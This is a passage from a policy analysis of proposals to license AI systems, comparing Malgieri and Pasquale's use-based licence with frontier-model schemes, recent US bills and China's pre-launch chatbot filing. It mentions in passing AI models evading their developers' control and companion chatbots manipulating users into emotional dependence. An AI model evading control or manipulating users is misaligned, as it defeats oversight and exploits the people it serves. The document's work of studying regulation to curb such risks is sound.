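Malgieri and Pasquale weaken this reply by conceding that small firms can also build high-risk systems. If software scores a student wrongly, the harm to her is the same whether a start-up or a large company made it. Requiring small firms to supply the same proof for the same use imposes the cost that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, but accepting less proof leaves some people with less protection. Public help with testing would ease this conflict because it could lower the cost without lowering the standard of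 proof.

Malgieri and Pasquale also suggest that a licensing law might "grandfather" older AI applications, treating them as already licensed. This would make the problem worse, because established companies could keep selling their existing products while newcomers had to apply. The law would also fail to protect the public from the systems most widely used when it took effect.

### Does a licence become a formality?

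Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, told *The Verge* that the licensing scheme witnesses had proposed to the Senate could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". In that case, she said, companies would say they had a licence and carry on as before, without real liability when their systems went wrong.

Malgieri and Pasquale agree that a licence isn't enough without audits and lawsuits. But they don't say whether a company could use its licence as a defence in court, and West's warning depends largely on that. Some US medical device makers already have such a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims for damages. Devices cleared through 510(k) generally don't get this protection. If an AI licence had the same effect,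 injured people might be worse off than if no licence were required. A licensing statute could avoid this by stating that a licence is no defence.

Guha and colleagues also give an example of weak enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results, with fines of thousands of dollars a day for late reporting. A study found that almost 55% of the trials it sampled had broken the rules, yet officials had avoided imposing penalties.

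Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, makes a more basic criticism in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), where he argues against relying on licences for the largest AI models. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally received theirs on terms meant to promote fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry got those terms weakened or removed. Wheeler concludes that the licences came to protect the businesses holding them more than the public. They also failed to stop unlicensed broadcasting, and he gives the example of a pirate station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter.

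This is awkward for Malgieri and Pasquale, who cite the FCC's licensing of airwaves and devices as a useful precedent. But the comparison is imperfect because airwaves are scarce, so giving a frequency to one broadcaster denies it to another. An authority could license any number of ranking tools, and a licence that every qualified company can get creates less of a monopoly.

Wheeler wants a dedicated AI regulator and standards that apply to everyone, based on a product's effects rather than its design. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits on radio interference. His approach is closer to Malgieri and Pasquale's than his title suggests, since the FCC's equipment rules also apply before a product goes on sale. Unlike under a licensing system, though, the manufacturers of many simple devices declare their own compliance, as most providers of high-risk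 AI do under the AI Act.

### Does a licence restrict speech?

Malgieri and Pasquale expect the objection that licensing AI violates free speech mainly in the United States, where courts have extended the First Amendment to many kinds of information processing. They compare an AI licence to a parade permit. A city may require parade permits for the sake of street safety, as long as it doesn't judge the marchers' message. American lawyers call this a restriction on the "time, place and manner" of speech.

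Malgieri and Pasquale infer from *ACLU v. Clearview AI* that a carefully designed AI licence might face "intermediate scrutiny", which broadly means that a rule must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview, which sold a facial recognition service, under an Illinois law that protects biometric data. Clearview claimed a First Amendment right to collect and analyse images of faces. In August 2021 an Illinois court found the law neutral about content and applied intermediate scrutiny.

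The case supports only part of that inference. A trial court let the lawsuit proceed, and the parties settled in 2022. And the Illinois law requires companies to get consent from the people whose faces they scan, not permission from an official. American courts are particularly suspicious of licences for speech, because an official can silence someone by refusing or delaying a licence.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider it sound policy to license powerful models by requiring government approval to train and release them. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but probably does protect the algorithms used to train it and the text people produce with it. A court might therefore treat the approval requirement as a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone speaks.

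A licensing scheme can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal has trouble meeting the first and last of these requirements, because "appropriateness" is hardly a clear standard and the purpose of their licence is to put the burden of proof on the provider.

Mark and Scher say that these safeguards are unnecessary if the scheme is neutral about content and regulates only time, place and manner. Even then, in the parade-permit case they cite, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court required adequate standards to guide officials. Whether the scheme is neutral about content depends on what the authority examines. It can check the error rates of ranking software without judging anyone's opinions. But to decide whether a companion chatbot is manipulative,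 it would have to look at what the chatbot tells people, and a court could well call that regulation of content. The government would then have to pass "strict scrutiny" by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Mark and Scher think that rules against AI help with biological weapons could pass this test, because the Supreme Court has accepted restrictions on speech that assists terrorists. Rules against emotional manipulation would be harder to defend under that precedent. They see administrative law as the larger obstacle to approval schemes. Congress would have to give an agency clear authority, and the agency's procedures might be too slow to keep up with AI.

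None of this would prevent the EU from requiring a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale expect free expression to receive far less protection there in such cases.

### What critics would do instead

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) criticize the draft AI Act's ex ante rules and would make liability the main tool instead. They argue that companies that must pay for breaches of the law will have to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it when something goes wrong. They would divide liability between developers and deployers according to how often a system is used and where the harm comes from, such as manipulated data or a change in the world.

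They also object that the draft Act required training data to be complete and free of errors, which real data almost never are. The adopted Act asks for this only "to the best extent possible". Their point that data go stale still applies to licences, because a system that was accurate when an authority tested it may not be a year later. Liability continues for as long as people use the system, whereas licensing needs renewals and audits to catch such changes.

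Malgieri and Pasquale object that litigation is slow and that money can't repair some wrongs. They don't reject liability, though, and welcomed the European Parliament's apparent support for presuming that the users of an AI system are at fault when someone claims damages.

Liability in the EU is a weak substitute for a licence for the harms that most concern Malgieri and Pasquale. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI output or failure behind the damage. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes defects easier to prove. It compensates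 for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination alone, so an applicant whom a ranking tool unfairly rejects must still rely on the GDPR and national discrimination law.

Another option is lighter ex ante rules. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains the Act's controls through the principles of precaution and proportionality. Precaution supports acting before harm is proven. Proportionality requires that a measure go no further than necessary, so a legislator would have to explain why outside audits or published test results wouldn't be enough. That would be easier to explain for emotion recognition than for a simple CV filter.

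Of these critics, only Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, cites Malgieri and Pasquale, and he cites their 2022 working paper, not the later article. He uses it to support the point that AI's complexity makes litigation expensive. He accepts that ex ante rules suit measurable harms such as biased decisions, but objects that they can't make chatbots trustworthy sources of information.

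A chatbot company may earn more by collecting data and holding people's attention than by serving them well. Abiri argues that even classifying chatbots as high-risk would leave this incentive in place, and that the cost of compliance could make advertising more tempting. He would rather treat chatbots like social media, and favours the Digital Services Act, stronger competition, narrower legal immunity for platforms and a duty to act in users' interests. He also wants local civil society groups to help decide how chatbots handle content.

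This criticism doesn't weaken the case for licensing ranking software, but it is a good criticism of licensing companion chatbots. A licence could have forced Replika's developer to add an age gate, but the developer would still have profited when users became attached to the app. Malgieri and Pasquale want providers to prove that their systems don't manipulate people. An authority could perhaps use that requirement to refuse a licence to an app that makes its money from emotional dependence, although Malgieri and Pasquale never discuss how a provider's business model should affect its licence.

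## Other proposals to license AI

Most other proposals to license AI cover different systems from the ones Malgieri and Pasquale would license. They vary in what needs a licence, who decides whether to grant it, when they decide, and which harms the licence should prevent.

### Two forerunners

Malgieri and Pasquale cite *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 article by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt. Tutt thought criminal law and damages claims would fail to control complex algorithms, and he proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The agency could keep an algorithm off the market until trials had proved it safe and effective. It could also require disclosure and restrict how people use the algorithm.

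Complexity matters much less to Malgieri and Pasquale than to Tutt, who is mainly concerned with algorithms whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. A simple points system for job applicants is easy to understand but can still disadvantage women, and Malgieri and Pasquale would examine it because employers use it to decide whom to hire. Tutt's agency might also examine it because of its potential for harm. His demand for proof of effectiveness would suit hiring tools well, because software that picked applicants no better than chance would fail even if it treated men and women alike.

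The other forerunner, from the German Data Ethics Commission, is closer to Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal. In 2019 the Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm. The lowest level would need no special rules, and the second would be subject to requirements such as transparency. The Commission thought a licence could be justified from the third level, where the potential for harm is appreciable or significant. It suggested continuous official oversight for the fourth level and a ban for the fifth.

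At roughly the point where the German commission recommended approval by an authority, the AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment.

### Licences for frontier models

In 2023 the debate moved to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving such models, quotes Sam Altman's support for risk assessments before deployment and for licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries. It also quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who told the Senate that models should have guarantees of security before deployment.

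In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues consider requiring licences to deploy frontier models and potentially to develop them. They define these as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They argue for regulation because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly.

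A deployment licence mainly addresses the second problem, because an authority can refuse release if the safeguards are weak. It does less about the third, since a thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the whole model even if the developer never meant to release it. A development licence could require proper security before training starts, but it would be more intrusive, because an authority would have to decide whether a company may build something nobody has yet been able to test.

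Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as one option among several and warn against both overregulating and moving too slowly. They also admit that their definition is too imprecise for a law, and suggest starting with models that take very large amounts of computing power to train. The paper has 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their involvement brings technical knowledge, but it also makes Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that licences would protect the largest companies somewhat more plausible.

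Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a US AI law in September 2023. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

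This framework covers frontier models and much of what Malgieri and Pasquale want to license, but its conditions apply mostly to the developer, so a company with a good testing programme could still sell a bad hiring tool. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported a tiered version, with requirements that would rise with the risk.

The senators and the institute both later moved away from a general licence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a narrower bill that the senators introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers to submit systems above a threshold of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The institute signed a September 2026 letter to the Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter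 asks for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but not for a licence.

### Staged approval in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would decide at several points whether a developer could continue.

The developer first consults the regulator informally and reports how much computation it plans to use for training. A model that needs more than 10²⁶ operations gets a full review, a threshold taken from a 2023 US executive order. A company would need about 30,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, to reach that threshold in about three months. The regulator could also choose to review a smaller model with unusual features.

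Next, the developer applies for permission to train. The application describes the model, its training data and where the developer intends to deploy it. It also sets out a timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. Most unusually, the developer must predict how capable the model will be at various points in training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the predictions, and training may not begin until the regulator approves.

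During training, the developer regularly tests saved versions of the model. If the results fall outside the predicted range, it must revise its forecasts and may have to improve security. The board can stop the training if, for instance, the model matches the best existing ones only a third of the way through. Developers thus have a reason to predict accurately, because they pay for unnecessary security if their forecast is too high and risk a pause if it is too low.

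While the model is still training, the developer and the regulator write two documents that will govern the decision on release. The certification basis lists every requirement the model must meet, and the second document sets out an experiment to demonstrate each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy it, with instructions for keeping it safe. Monitoring continues after release, and the regulator can order a recall.

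Like Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, *Certified Safe* puts the burden of proof on the company. It is far more specific about procedure and settles some questions they leave open, such as when a company must apply and what document the authority examines. But it protects commercially sensitive information, much as the FAA does, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale favour publication.

The hardest part is writing the certification basis. Aviation rules can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Novel designs get extra rules, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 sets of them. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models. *Certified Safe* doesn't attempt one, and suggests that early versions might rely more on general principles until regulators gain experience. At first, the standard for a frontier licence would be about as vague as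 Malgieri and Pasquale's "appropriateness", and harder to test, because an authority can't check the safeguards by letting a model help start an epidemic.

The FAA's record is also less reassuring than *Certified Safe* suggests. The two deaths it cites in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024 do not include the 346 people killed when Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Even a strict licence can therefore come to depend on self-assessment when the company knows more than the regulator.

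### What each kind of licence would miss

| Proposal | What needs a licence | When | Who decides | Main harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malgieri and Pasquale | A high-risk system for a particular use | Before sale | An unnamed public authority | Discrimination, error, manipulation, insecurity |
| Tutt | An algorithm in a risky class | Before sale | A new federal agency | Unsafe or ineffective algorithms |
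| German Data Ethics Commission | A system with at least appreciable potential for harm | Before use | A public authority | Harm to individuals and society |
| Anderljung and colleagues | A frontier model | Before deployment, possibly before development | A government regulator | Severe risks to public safety |
| Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) | The developer of a general-purpose or high-risk model | Before deployment | An independent oversight body | Both of the above kinds |
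| *Certified Safe* | A model above a computing threshold | Before training and before deployment | A new federal agency | Catastrophe and theft, with some attention to bias |

A frontier licence would not cover the CV-ranking tool, because a small company can train such a tool on a few thousand past applications, using a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues leave out narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they think more targeted rules should cover them. If the company builds its tool on a licensed frontier model instead, *Certified Safe* still wouldn't require anyone to examine the rankings, because its approval covers the model, not the products other companies build on it.

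Licensing AI by use would miss a general-purpose model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The developer doesn't market the model for that purpose, so it doesn't fall into any listed high-risk area, and the person misusing it is unlikely to apply for a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale's broader wording applies to all AI before it goes on sale, so it would include the model. But most of the GDPR principles concern the treatment of people whose data a system processes, so they would do little to help an authority judge whether the model makes biological attacks easier.

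A companion chatbot like Replika could escape both kinds of licensing, because it is not a listed high-risk use and could run on a model well below the computing threshold.

That threshold also becomes a worse measure of danger over time. *Certified Safe* notes that Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021 on a widely used test of knowledge with one fortieth as many parameters. Dangerous models may therefore fall below a fixed threshold, but lowering it could bring the regulator more applications than it can manage. A use-based licence avoids this problem because software that ranks job applicants affects them in the same way however much computation it needed.

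### The United States

The US government has no power to require such a licence, and for some time it moved away from the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts OpenAI's early advocacy of licensing with a later period when the federal government opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 revived the idea of review before release, but only on a voluntary basis. Developers can give federal agencies early access to new frontier models, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft AI law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

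They introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts a model that evades its developer's control among the risks, but not a model whose output only repeats what people can already find elsewhere. A biased hiring tool would fall well outside the bill's scope.

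Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, by September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. The same month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff endorsed independent monitors inside AI companies. He introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December.

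*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act with a revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

Only the MONITOR Act would create a licence in the strict sense, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already wait for the government's view before release, even though the June order doesn't require them to seek it.

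The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations for testing, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as one for serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

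*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to order recalls is effectively an approval regulator. This overlooks what happens when the regulator does nothing. Suppose it has enough staff to review ten models a year and developers finish fifteen. Under a licence, five models have to wait. Under a power to block, those five can go on sale without review unless something alarms the regulator in time. A slow regulator therefore burdens developers under a licence and the public under a power to block. Malgieri and Pasquale's presumption of unlawfulness places that burden on developers.

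The SAFE AI Act goes further than Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal in one respect, because it would require developers to test advanced models before deploying them internally. Their licence is for systems that companies want to sell, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without one. However, none of the three bills would require approval for ordinary hiring software.

### China's approval before launch

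China already regulates public chatbots before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers most public chatbots. The rules don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

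The provider first assesses its own service or hires someone to assess it. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. The office reviews and tests the service before passing the application to the national regulator. The law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the provider waits for the authorities to accept it before opening the service to the public. Baidu, for example, opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August 2023, after getting approval.

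Products that use an already approved model through a technical interface can register locally through a simpler process. This registration plays much the same role as the general permits Italy and France once issued for data processing.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a 2024 technical document, which a national standard has since replaced. The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex or age. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services.

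A provider must test its chatbot on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that the authorities think it should refuse, and it must refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. An authority can therefore set a pass mark even for a product with no fixed task. But these tests measure a chatbot's answers to set questions, which are easier to check than whether it will manipulate someone over months of use.

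The national regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The totals don't show how many providers failed or gave up, or how carefully officials examined the rest. Political control is also a central purpose of the scheme, and it is the danger that American courts see in licences for speech.

The filing covers a kind of product that Malgieri and Pasquale thought the draft AI Act neglected, and it includes discrimination among the harms. But it would not cover a hiring tool that an employer built for its own use. In December 2025 the regulator also published draft rules for companion chatbots like Replika. The draft would require a security assessment at launch and another once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. Malgieri and Pasquale also suggest a threshold of 1 million people,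 but the Chinese draft would protect users before a service reached that size.
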